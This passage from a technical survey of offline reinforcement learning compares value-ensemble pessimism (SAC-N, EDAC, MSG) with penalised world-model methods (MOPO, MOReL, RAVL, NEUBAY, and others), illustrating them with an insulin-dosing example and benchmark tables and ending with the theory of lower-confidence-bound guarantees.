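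If five networks value 4 units at 2.0 and their slopes lie between 0.09 and 0.11 per unit, their estimates for 9 units lie between 2.45 and 2.55. These estimates are close together even though nobody gave that dose. With slopes between −0.5 and 0.7, the estimates would range from −0.5 to 5.5, and using the lowest one would rule the dose out.

EDAC, short for ensemble-diversified actor-critic, adds a term to the loss that penalises similar gradients:

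$$\frac{\eta}{N-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\big\langle\nabla_a Q_i(s,a),\,\nabla_a Q_j(s,a)\big\rangle.$$

The gradients are scaled to length 1, so each term is the cosine of the angle between two networks' gradients at a recorded action. η sets the strength of these terms. The networks can still assign the same value to the recorded action. An and colleagues also tried forcing the values at recorded actions apart, which made the networks disagree about familiar actions too. Training on Walker2d's expert data then failed, with returns of at most 511 compared with EDAC's 5,236.

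EDAC averaged 85.2 on the locomotion datasets, about the same as SAC-N, while using far fewer networks. On Hopper's medium data, 50 networks scored 7.3 without the extra term and 101.6 with it. The term also helped on the pen task with human demonstrations, which has only 5,000 transitions. EDAC scored 52.1 on that task, compared with 25.8 for behavior cloning and 9.5 for SAC-N. But on random Hopper data, the usual strength of η = 1 cut the score from 25.3 to 6.7, so An and colleagues left the term out for that dataset.

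These results partly answer a doubt raised in the conservative Q-learning paper, where Kumar and colleagues wrote that uncertainty-based methods had generally performed poorly offline because they need very accurate uncertainty estimates. In their Hopper tests, even the minimum of 20 networks' estimates was far too high, and smaller ensembles overestimated even more. On the medium data, the excess was 26 trillion with two networks and 1.1 trillion with ten. Twenty networks were probably far too few, since SAC-N used 500 on that dataset and 50 were not enough without diversification.

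The two papers still conflict on Hopper's medium-replay data. An and colleagues found that five networks were enough, but Kumar and colleagues found large overestimates with 20. An and colleagues used a later release of the datasets with some bugs fixed, which may explain part of the difference.

### Shared and independent targets

In SAC-N and EDAC, all the networks train towards the same target, which already contains the pessimistic minimum. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, argue for giving each network its own target,

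$$y_i=r+\gamma\,Q_i(s',\pi(s')),$$

and applying the pessimism only when the actor uses the estimates. The two approaches can give very different penalties, because one adds up the uncertainty of later steps before measuring the spread and the other does so afterwards.

Their analysis covers extremely wide networks, a fixed policy, and a penalty of one standard deviation. Let $d_i$ be the part of network $i$'s estimates at the next state-action pairs that comes from its random starting weights and that a round of training does not remove. Let the matrix $B$ describe how repeated backups combine these differences. The eventual penalties are

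$$\text{independent: }\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_i\big[(B\,d_i)^2\big]},\qquad \text{shared: }B\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_i\big[d_i^2\big]}.$$

The independent penalty is a standard deviation, so it cannot be negative. The shared penalty is a weighted sum of standard deviations, and weights in $B$ can be negative because raising a network's value at one pair can lower it at another. Suppose the weights for three pairs are 1, −0.6 and −0.6, and the standard deviation at each pair is 1. The shared penalty is then −0.2, which raises the estimate. If the differences at the three pairs are unrelated, the independent penalty is 1.31.

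When all the weights are positive, shared targets instead make the penalty too large. In an endless chain of states with a spread of 1 at each step and γ = 0.99, the penalties from shared targets add up to 100. With independent targets, the penalty is about 7 because unrelated differences partly cancel.

Ghasemipour and colleagues checked the first fault in 1,000 small random simulations with linear models. In 221 of them, the shared penalty turned into a bonus for at least one state-action pair. They then built MSG (model standard-deviation gradients), which uses independent targets and trains the actor on the mean minus four or eight standard deviations. These are its AntMaze scores beside those of earlier methods:

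| Maze | Conservative Q-learning | Implicit Q-learning | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium-play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| medium-diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| large-play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| large-diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Versions with shared targets failed completely on these mazes, although their code differed from MSG's by only two lines. On locomotion with four networks, the shared minimum matched MSG, while a shared mean minus standard deviation did worse than a single network. With 64 networks, the shared minimum got much worse on 7 of 12 datasets. SAC-N and EDAC also use shared targets and do well on locomotion, but An and colleagues did not test either method on mazes.

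### When the networks agree and are wrong

Disagreement between the networks shows how much an estimate depends on their random starting weights, but it does not measure errors they all share. Shared errors are likely because the networks usually have the same architecture and learn from the same records. If the true value of a dose is 1 but all five networks estimate it at close to 5, taking the minimum still gives a value close to 5.

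The networks can agree on a value that is too high when a rare action has a lucky outcome in the data, because they all learn from that same outcome. Adding more networks does not fix this, since it adds no new records of the action.

Narrow datasets cause a similar problem. In *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an ensemble trained on Hopper's expert and medium-expert data was overconfident about actions outside the data. Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that ensembles may not be enough on their own when the data contain only expert behaviour, since there are no examples of worse actions to learn from. For such cases, MSG adds a penalty like that of conservative Q-learning. Some of MSG's maze results also used this penalty, so they cannot be credited to disagreement alone.

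Choosing among many actions makes the problem worse. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) replaces the ensemble with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a mean and a standard deviation. If the model is well calibrated, the true value of any one action has a 99.87% chance of being above a lower bound set three standard deviations below the mean. But the method compares several hundred actions and takes the one with the highest bound, so this figure does not apply to the action it chooses. If the errors were independent, there would be a 33% chance that at least one of 300 bounds was above the true value of its action.

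### Adjusting the pessimism and using fewer networks

The right amount of pessimism varies between datasets, and some recent methods try to set it automatically. *UNIQ* (2026) uses conformal calibration, a family of methods that set error margins from observed errors. It applies the penalty to the value of the next state:

$$y=r+\gamma\big[\bar V(s')-\kappa\,\sigma(s')\big],$$

where $\bar V$ is the ensemble's estimate of the state's value, σ its disagreement and κ the strength of the penalty.

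In *Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) learn the strength of the penalty during training. They lower the Bellman target by β times the ensemble's spread. They also sample actions from the current policy, use a density model to pick out those unlike the data, and lower their values by ω times the spread. The rule for learning ω looks doubtful because it can only weaken the penalty, even if the values are still too high. It minimises ω times the gap between the lowered value and the current one, and that gap is itself ω times the spread, so the loss is smallest when ω is zero.

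The method still averaged 84.5 over 15 locomotion datasets. EDAC's published scores on datasets with the same names average 82.9. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments.

The pessimistic auxiliary policy of Zhang and colleagues aims to get the same warning with less computation, using only the two Q-networks that many actor-critic methods already have. The standard deviation of two estimates is half the gap between them, so the mean minus one standard deviation is the lower estimate. The method moves the policy's proposed action a short distance in the direction that raises this lower estimate fastest, and uses the moved action in training. The distance shrinks to zero as training goes on.

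Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the ensemble's members share most of their weights. In each layer, a member has only two vectors of its own, which modify a common weight matrix. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, that is 512 numbers per member instead of 65,536. They report state-of-the-art results on D4RL using close to the computing resources of a single network.

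Sharing weights may also make the ensemble's members more alike. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested three ensembles that need less computation, one of them very similar in design, and all three were unreliable on AntMaze and failed at most settings. *Boosting Extrapolation Capabilities in Model-free Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead keeps independent training and makes the networks' gradients differ at unseen states as well as unseen actions. It also reports needing fewer networks.

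Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, replace the ensemble with one trained network, $u$, and one fixed random network, $g$. They invent a reward for which $g$ is the correct Q-function:

$$r_g=g(s,a)-\gamma\,g(s',a').$$

The network $u$ learns from this reward by Bellman backups on the dataset, with $a'$ chosen by the policy under evaluation. The correct output is $g$, so the squared difference between $u$ and $g$ measures how well the data determine the policy's value. Suppose γ is 0.67 and the policy's next dose is unseen, with $g$ = 0.3 and $u$ = −0.2. This error of 0.5 causes an error of about 0.34 at the recorded dose before it, so the measure also reflects missing data at later steps.

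Zanger and colleagues proved that, for infinitely wide networks, this measure equals the variance of an ensemble of independently trained networks. It also matched large ensembles in an offline test where agents had to recognise and reject tasks they could not perform. But because it reproduces an ensemble's variance, it should also miss errors that the ensemble's members share.

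## Learned world models with uncertainty penalties

A *dynamics model*, also called a world model, is a network that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and usually the reward. Value networks can give different estimates for an unfamiliar action, but they cannot predict what would follow from it. Each hour in the insulin records provides one training example for the dynamics model, with the patient's condition and dose as the input and the next hour's readings as the output.

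The trained model can then simulate the patient. The policy chooses a dose, the model predicts the readings an hour later, the policy chooses again, and so on. This sequence of simulated steps is called a *rollout*. If the policy gives 9 units, the model predicts the outcome, so the critic no longer depends only on its own extrapolation.

In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) expected learning a dynamics model to generalise better than learning a Q-function directly. A dynamics model learns from every transition, even when rewards are rare, and its targets are recorded next states instead of another network's estimates. It can also generate states outside the dataset.

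Most methods of this kind follow a recipe from model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), an online algorithm:

1. Train an ensemble of dynamics models on the dataset.
2. Draw states from the dataset and run the current policy in the model for a few steps from each.
3. Train the actor and critic on a mixture of these imagined transitions and recorded ones.
4. Return to step 2 with the updated policy.

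The rollouts are short, often between one and five steps, because each prediction becomes the input for the next and errors accumulate.

The policy can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes, which researchers call *model exploitation*. Suppose the records contain few doses above 4 units, and the model predicts that 9 units would lower a patient's glucose from 200 to 150 when it would really fall to 60. The dose earns the full reward in the model, so training makes the policy choose it, and no trial on a real patient corrects the prediction. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) reports that policies trained in a learned model without any safeguard became about as good as those from BCQ and BEAR, but on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d they could deteriorate quickly after a few hundred rounds of improvement.

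### From model error to a reward penalty

MOPO (model-based offline policy optimisation) lowers the reward wherever the model may be wrong. To find out how large the penalty should be, Yu and colleagues compared the expected discounted return of a policy $\pi$ in the real environment, $\eta(\pi)$, with its return in the model, $\hat\eta(\pi)$. The derivation assumes a known reward function, so only the dynamics can be wrong.

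Imagine running the policy for $j$ steps in the model and then switching to the real environment. With $j$ = 0 the return is $\eta(\pi)$, and as $j$ grows it approaches $\hat\eta(\pi)$. Moving the switch one step later replaces a single real transition with a predicted one. This changes the return by $\gamma^{j+1}$ times the average of

$$G(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}[V^\pi(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}[V^\pi(s')]$$

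at the state and action where the change occurs. Here $\hat T$ and $T$ are the learned and true dynamics, and $V^\pi(s')$ is the true value of following π from $s'$. Adding up the changes gives

$$\hat\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi)=\gamma\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[G(s_t,a_t)],$$

where the states and actions come from running π in the model. A prediction error therefore matters only if the policy encounters it and the predicted state has a different value from the real one. Predicting a glucose of 150 instead of 155 changes little, but predicting 150 instead of 60 could change the value a great deal.

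Nobody can compute $G$ directly, because it depends on the policy's true value function. But if every reward lies between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, no value can be further from zero than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so

$$|G(s,a)|\le\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D(s,a).$$

$D(s,a)$ is the sum, over all possible next states, of the absolute difference between the predicted and true probabilities. (Yu and colleagues also give a version based on the distance between the predicted and true next states. It requires a limit on how quickly values change from one state to another, which is usually impossible to check.)

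Now suppose that an error estimate $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as $D(s,a)$ everywhere. MOPO trains the policy on the penalised reward

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\gamma\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The penalties along a rollout add up to at least the largest amount by which the model could overestimate the return, so the penalised return, $\tilde\eta(\pi)$, is never higher than the true return.

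Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest penalised return, and let $\epsilon_u(\pi)$ be the expected discounted total of $u$ along π's rollouts in the model. For any policy π,

$$\eta(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \tilde\eta(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ \tilde\eta(\pi)\ =\ \hat\eta(\pi)-\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\ \ge\ \eta(\pi)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi).$$

MOPO's policy thus has a return at least as high as any other policy's return minus 2λ times that other policy's expected model error. The factor is 2 because the penalty lowers the other policy's score and the model may also underestimate its return.

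The behaviour policy should have a small $\epsilon_u$, because the model learned from its data, so MOPO should do at least about as well as that policy. The guarantee also covers policies that leave the data, but it weakens as their model error grows, and very quickly when the horizon is long. If $r_{\max}$ = 1, γ = 0.99 and $u$ is 0.01 at every step, the guarantee permits a shortfall of 198, while all possible returns lie between −100 and 100. At the insulin study's γ of 0.67, the same error permits a shortfall of 0.12, with returns between about −3 and 3.

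### The uncertainty estimate used in practice

The guarantee holds only if $u$ bounds the model's error, which nobody can check without knowing the true dynamics. In practice, each network in MOPO's ensemble predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the next state, and $u$ is the largest of these standard deviations. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. They also tune λ instead of using the value from the derivation, since λ should be larger if $u$ underestimates the error and smaller if $u$ overestimates it.

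Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, classify MOPO's estimate as a measure of randomness in the outcome. The simulated bodies in D4RL are deterministic, so the error there comes entirely from limited data and the limits of the network. They also tested two alternatives that take account of disagreement between the networks. Suppose three networks predict a patient's glucose after each of two doses, all with a standard deviation of 10:

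| Dose | Predicted means | Largest standard deviation | Largest gap between means | Standard deviation of the combined prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 148, 150, 152 | 10 | 4 | 10.1 |
| 9 units | 60, 100, 150 | 10 | 90 | 38.2 |

MOPO would penalise both doses equally, even though the networks' predictions for 9 units differ. Its uncertainty estimate works if the networks also predict a wider spread for unfamiliar doses, but training does not require this where there are no records.

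An ensemble may not be necessary. Benechehab and colleagues replaced it with a single model that predicts the features of the next state one at a time, using the features already predicted as inputs. With well-calibrated uncertainty, this model outperformed an ensemble on D4RL when used in MOPO.

### MOReL's hard stop and COMBO's value penalty

MOReL divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. Kidambi and colleagues trained four dynamics models and classified a pair as unknown if any two models' predictions differed by more than a chosen threshold. In their modified model, an unknown pair leads to a state called HALT, where the rollout stays and receives a reward of −κ at every step. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes MOReL's approach as truncation and MOPO's as a negative bonus.

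MOPO and MOReL treat a brief risk differently. Suppose the best plan passes through one uncertain step and then returns to familiar states. MOPO subtracts λ$u$ from the reward for that step and lets the rollout continue. MOReL sends the rollout to the HALT state, which has a value of −100 if κ = 1 and γ = 0.99. Yu and colleagues see the chance to take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states as a potential advantage of a soft penalty. The disadvantage is that a large enough overestimate by the model can outweigh the penalty.

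MOReL's guarantee depends on how soon the best policy would enter the unknown region. The loss from stopping there is weighted by $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the step at which the policy first enters it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the weight is 0.90 after 10 steps and 0.007 after 500. Kidambi and colleagues also found that, throughout training, returns in the modified model closely followed those in the simulator and never substantially exceeded them.

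COMBO, which Yu, Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes the critic pessimistic instead of penalizing the model's rewards. It extends conservative Q-learning to model-generated data, lowering the Q-values of state-action pairs that the dataset does not support. It therefore needs no explicit estimate of the model's uncertainty, which helps if such estimates are unreliable.

### Results on D4RL and on new tasks

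These are average normalised scores over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, taken from the original papers. MBPO uses a learned model without a penalty, and BRAC is the version that applies its penalty in the backup.

| Data | BRAC | Conservative Q-learning | MBPO | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 13.5 | 17.7 | 14.6 | 20.2 | 38.8 |
| medium | 53.0 | 68.5 | 15.3 | 29.4 | 71.8 |
| medium-replay | 15.9 | 42.5 | 39.8 | 53.2 | 61.2 |
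| medium-expert | 37.6 | 90.7 | 24.4 | 43.9 | 85.9 |

The learned model helped even without a penalty. MBPO averaged 23.5 over the 12 datasets, compared with 4.1 for soft actor-critic, which has no model. MOPO's penalty raised the average to 36.7. MOPO did relatively well on varied data but poorly on the medium datasets. Yu and colleagues attribute the poor results to a lack of variety in the recorded actions.

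MOReL scored much higher than MOPO, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the hard stop, because the two methods also train their policies differently. In later evaluations on newer releases of the datasets, MOPO averaged 70.3, slightly above COMBO's 66.8. MOPO's low original scores may therefore be due in large part to the data and tuning.

An uncertainty penalty cannot make up for missing data. When Kidambi and colleagues trained MOReL on data from a random policy instead of a partly trained one, its return was lower on both Hopper (2,354 instead of 3,642) and Ant (1,001 instead of 3,663).

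Yu and colleagues designed two further tasks to test whether a policy could go beyond its data. They took all the experience of agents that had learned to run forward and recalculated the rewards for a different goal. In *halfcheetah-jump*, the agent has to jump as high as possible while running. In *ant-angle*, a four-legged robot has to run at a 30-degree angle instead of straight ahead.

| | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle |
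|---|---|---|
| Average episode in the data | −1,023 | 867 |
| Best episode in the data | 1,809 | 2,312 |
| BEAR | 17 | 1,658 |
| BRAC | 871 | 2,333 |
| MBPO | 2,971 | 14 |
| MOPO | 4,017 | 2,531 |

On halfcheetah-jump, MOPO's return was more than twice that of the best recorded episode. MBPO also beat that episode by a wide margin, which means that much of the gain came from the learned model rather than the penalty. The penalty mattered more on ant-angle, where MBPO failed. MOPO's lead there was small. It beat the best recorded episode by 9% and BRAC by about 200 points, while MOPO and BRAC each varied by nearly 140 points between training runs.

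A policy can outperform the best episode in the data by stitching together parts of different episodes, so a higher return alone does not prove that it left the data. However, Yu and colleagues' images of the learned behaviour suggest that their policy reached states absent from the data.

### Failure with a perfect model

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether errors in the model were the only problem. They replaced the learned model with the true simulator and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and similar methods become zero, and the methods reduce to the same basic procedure.

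When the true dynamics replaced the learned model, performance fell sharply in two of the three environments. The average score of MOBILE, the strongest penalised method in the comparison, fell from 97.6 to 7.6 over three Walker2d datasets and from 107.7 to 31.6 over three Hopper datasets. Its HalfCheetah average fell only from 84.8 to 76.4, with scores on the medium and medium-replay data barely changing.

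Sims and colleagues conclude that all existing methods with dynamics penalties fail in this way. This conclusion is reasonable for methods that follow the MBPO recipe but less certain for MOReL, because Kidambi and colleagues trained its policy with a policy-gradient method instead of the actor-critic used in this test. COMBO's penalty does not depend on model uncertainty, so it would not disappear with a perfect model.

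The explanation lies in the short rollouts. MOPO's theory assumes that rollouts continue indefinitely, but in practice they stop after a few steps. Sims and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a diagram of two rollouts, one ending in a state C and the other in a state D. Suppose that each lasts three steps, and that they run from Z through A and B to C, and from A through B and C to D. The critic then learns from these transitions:

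| Transition | State whose value the update changes | State whose value the target uses |
|---|---|---|
| Z to A | Z | A |
| A to B | A | B |
| B to C | B | C |
| C to D | C | D |

C is the last state of one rollout but also occurs in the middle of the other, so training updates its value. D occurs only at the end of a rollout, so training never corrects its value, even though the target for C uses it.

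A state is *edge-of-reach* if some policy can reach it on the final step of a rollout but no policy can reach it sooner. More rollouts do not correct its estimated value, because every rollout that reaches it ends there. As with unseen actions in ordinary offline Q-learning, the policy learns to move toward edge-of-reach states whose values are overestimated, and backups spread the error to earlier states. With γ = 0.99, an error of 10 at the final state of a five-step rollout adds 9.6 to the value four steps earlier.

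### Evidence from rewards and a small test problem

Model exploitation and the edge-of-reach problem predict different rewards. A policy that exploits the model should collect unrealistically high rewards in its rollouts. Sims and colleagues examined this in runs with a learned model and no penalty, where Q-values rose above $10^{10}$. At γ = 0.99, only rewards of around $10^8$ per step could justify such values, but the sampled rewards stayed below 10. They were also no higher than the true rewards:

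| Dataset | Average reward in the model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The exploding values must therefore have come from bootstrapping. Model error may have had smaller effects, but it cannot account for an explosion of this size.

A small test problem gives more direct evidence of the cause. A point moves around a plane with known dynamics, and rollouts last 10 steps instead of the full 30. Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training, then the policy began to move toward places it had not visited. From about round 160 it reached edge-of-reach states, its Q-values grew without limit, and it eventually moved toward an arbitrary edge state regardless of reward. Sims and colleagues then repeated the training, supplying correct values only for edge-of-reach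 states. This solved the problem completely, although these states made up only 0.4% of those sampled.

Sims and colleagues suggest that dynamics penalties had worked because they discourage edge-of-reach states by accident, since both model uncertainty and edge-of-reach states tend to occur far from the data. On three datasets, MOPO's penalty had correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 with the disagreement between value networks, their measure for detecting edge-of-reach states. These correlations are moderate at best, so the overlap is probably only part of the explanation.

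### RAVL's value ensemble

Sims and colleagues' remedy, reach-aware value learning (RAVL), removes the dynamics penalty and adds an ensemble of Q-networks. As in SAC-N, all the networks train towards the minimum of the ensemble's estimates, and RAVL adds EDAC's term to make their gradients differ. Ten networks were enough on every dataset except Hopper's medium-expert data, which needed 30.

The same minimum has a different effect when the training data come from a model. EDAC trains its networks on recorded actions, so their value estimates differ for actions the behaviour policy would not have taken. RAVL also trains its networks on the current policy's own rollouts, which include many such actions, so their estimates should differ mainly for states that occur only at the end of a rollout. The policy can therefore depart further from recorded behaviour without a penalty.

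With the true dynamics, RAVL averaged 87.7 on HalfCheetah, 103.3 on Hopper and 97.0 on Walker2d, each slightly better than with a learned model. However, Sims and colleagues retuned one setting for the true dynamics. The penalised methods had no equivalent setting to adjust because their penalties were zero.

With learned models, RAVL averaged 77.3 over 12 locomotion datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE, 76.0 for EDAC and 70.3 for MOPO. RAVL is therefore not clearly better than EDAC, a value ensemble without a model. It did better than EDAC on some varied data, such as HalfCheetah's medium-replay dataset, where it scored 74.9 to EDAC's 61.3. Sims and colleagues estimate that RAVL's total training time was about 70% shorter than MOBILE's.

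They note that dynamics models for the main benchmarks are very accurate, so the edge-of-reach problem is the main source of error there. When they trained policies from camera images, keeping the dynamics penalty alongside the value ensemble improved performance. RAVL addresses the edge-of-reach problem, but harder prediction problems may still require protection against errors in the dynamics model.

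### Longer rollouts with little or no penalty

A longer rollout also makes the value of its last state less important. After $H$ imagined steps, the target is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\hat r_{t+j}+\gamma^H Q(\hat s_{t+H},\hat a_{t+H}),$$

where hats mark the model's predictions and the policy's actions in them. At γ = 0.99, the final Q-value has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, extended Sims and colleagues' analysis in this direction. Their method, NEUBAY, has no uncertainty penalty and often runs rollouts of 64 to 512 steps.

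Ni and colleagues treat an ensemble of 100 dynamics models as a sample of environments that might be the real one. Each rollout uses a single model, and the policy has a memory of earlier steps, so it can learn to infer which environment it is in and adapt.

Ni and colleagues illustrate the benefit of NEUBAY's approach with a choice between two options over 100 rounds. The first has a 50% chance of giving a reward of 1 each round, and the data contain nothing about the second. A sufficiently penalised policy always takes the first. NEUBAY tries the second briefly and keeps it if its rewards are higher, losing a little reward if they are lower. Such a policy experiments after deployment, which would be hard to justify for insulin dosing. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

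NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to end rollouts, stopping when the models' disagreement exceeds its highest level in the dataset. Unlike MOReL, it adds no penalty when it stops, and the target bootstraps from the last state. Layer normalisation in the dynamics model keeps predictions from growing out of control during long rollouts.

When Ni and colleagues lowered the stopping threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data, rollouts became shorter and the average score on D4RL locomotion fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Q-values rose far above actual performance, much as the edge-of-reach account predicts. Adding a small penalty left the average at about 80, while a large one reduced it to 57.4.

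| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Best compared method |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 28.8 | 64.9 |

(For Adroit and AntMaze, the last column includes only methods with a learned model.)

NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, but on only 3 of 15 with medium-quality behaviour and narrow coverage. Adding a penalty raised its score on Hopper's medium data from 54.2 to 105.8, but penalties made its AntMaze results worse, so pessimism still helped on some narrow datasets but not all. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings per dataset by running policies in the true environment, as earlier researchers had done.

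Another way to lengthen rollouts is to make each prediction cover more time. Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, trained a model to predict the state after a sequence of actions. If each sequence has 10 actions, a 100-step rollout needs 10 predictions instead of 100, so errors have fewer chances to accumulate. Their method, MAC, also has no uncertainty penalty.

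MAC instead restricts the actions. It samples several action sequences from a flow-matching model of past behaviour and chooses the one with the highest estimated value, much as BCQ does with single actions. The dynamics model therefore mostly receives inputs like those in its training data. On datasets of up to 100 million transitions, MAC performed best among the model-based methods tested, particularly on long robot-manipulation tasks.

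### RWM-O on a four-legged robot

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, applied an uncertainty penalty to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Their model, RWM-O, uses the previous 32 observations to predict what follows, at 50 steps a second. Its uncertainty estimate is the variance of the mean predictions from five output networks that share one base. In a test of long predictions, this estimate rose along with the actual error.

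Li and colleagues trained walking policies in imagined rollouts with MOPO's penalised reward, replacing soft actor-critic with proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient algorithm. They then compared different penalty strengths:

| Penalty strength λ | Result under the real dynamics |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | high reward in the model, but collisions or failure to walk |
| 1.0 | effective walking |
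| 2.0 or more | standing still or making small, ineffective movements |

With weak penalties, the rewards in the model were high but real performance was poor. Sims and colleagues looked for this pattern on D4RL and did not find it. Model exploitation can thus be a serious problem for a robot whose movements are harder to predict, even if edge-of-reach states explain most failures on simpler benchmarks.

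In simulation, the method outperformed conservative Q-learning, MOPO and MBPO on a robot arm, a humanoid and ANYmal D, with the largest gains in walking. Li and colleagues then trained a policy using only data from a physical ANYmal D, which recorded about an hour, or 180,000 transitions, while following random velocity commands inside a safety boundary. The policy walked on the real robot, but the evidence is a video without measurements of success or reliability.

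The recordings came from an expert controller and contained no falls or collisions. The penalty kept the new policy near this data, but Li and colleagues found that this was not enough to make training fully stable. The recordings also lacked labels for when the feet and knees touched the ground, which made some predicted rewards unreliable. Li and colleagues suggest adding simulated data with those labels, but this would require the physics simulator that the method was meant to replace.

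## What pessimism can guarantee, and what the data must cover

Value ensembles, conservative Q-learning and penalised world models all choose actions using deliberately low estimates of their value. The simplest setting for this idea is a *bandit* problem, which has a single decision and no later states. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a dataset has 1,000 records of action A, with a mean reward of 0.6, and one record of action B, with a reward of 1. A method that chooses the action with the highest average reward would pick B.

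The lower confidence bound here subtracts a margin for sampling error instead of a multiple of an ensemble's standard deviation. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the true mean reward of an action with $n$ independent records has at least a 95% chance of being above

$$\text{average}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

The bound is 0.6 − 0.04 = 0.56 for A and 1 − 1.22 = −0.22 for B, so a pessimistic algorithm picks A. B would need eight records, all with a reward of 1, for its bound to exceed A's.

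Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* that choosing the action with the highest average reward in the data can fail even when nearly all the data come from the best action. In their example, the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, and every other action gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If ten of the worse actions have one record each, there is a 94% chance that at least one of those records shows a 1. An action with such a record then has the highest average and is chosen, although its expected reward is only 0.25.

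Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give a short proof of why lower bounds help. Let $R(a)$ be an action's true mean reward, $R^-(a)$ its lower bound, $a^*$ the best action and $\hat a$ the action with the highest lower bound. If all the bounds hold,

$$R(a^*)-R(\hat a)\ \le\ R(a^*)-R^-(\hat a)\ \le\ R(a^*)-R^-(a^*).$$

The first step holds because $\hat a$ is worth at least its lower bound, and the second because no action has a higher lower bound than $\hat a$. The bound on the loss therefore depends only on the uncertainty about the best action, however badly the data cover the others. If A is best, the loss is at most about 0.08. If B is best, this bound is useless, but the same argument with A in place of $a^*$ shows that the chosen action is at most 0.08 worse than A.

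### Errors that correlate with choices

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended this reasoning to tasks with $H$ steps and no discounting. Let $\hat Q_h$ be the learned Q-function for step $h$, and let $\iota_h(s,a)$ be the exact Bellman backup of the next step's learned values minus $\hat Q_h(s,a)$. A negative ι is an overestimate. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by exactly

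$$-\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]\;+\;\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]\;+\;\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\hat Q_h(s_h,\pi^*)-\hat Q_h(s_h,\hat\pi)\big].$$

Jin and colleagues call the first sum *spurious correlation*. It adds up the overestimates along the learned policy's path, where the same data determine both the errors and the path. Unbiased errors would cancel on average for a policy fixed in advance, but not for a greedy one, because of the optimizer's curse.

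The middle sum, *intrinsic uncertainty*, adds up the errors along the best policy's path. The last sum is the optimisation error, which is never positive if the learned policy is greedy. In the two-action example, suppose A is really worth 0.6 and B 0.5:

| | Choosing by average | Choosing by lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 0.5 | −0.04 |
| Intrinsic uncertainty | 0 | 0.04 |
| Optimisation error | −0.4 | 0 |
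| Shortfall | 0.1 | 0 |

Pessimism subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ from each estimated backup. If the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error at every state-action pair, no learned value is higher than its exact backup. The spurious correlation then cannot add to the shortfall, and ι is at most 2Γ, so

$$\text{shortfall}\ \le\ 2\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

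The bound depends only on the penalties along the best policy's path, even though the algorithm is not given that path, so the number of records elsewhere does not affect it. In a tabular problem with deterministic outcomes, each penalty on the path is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records at that step.

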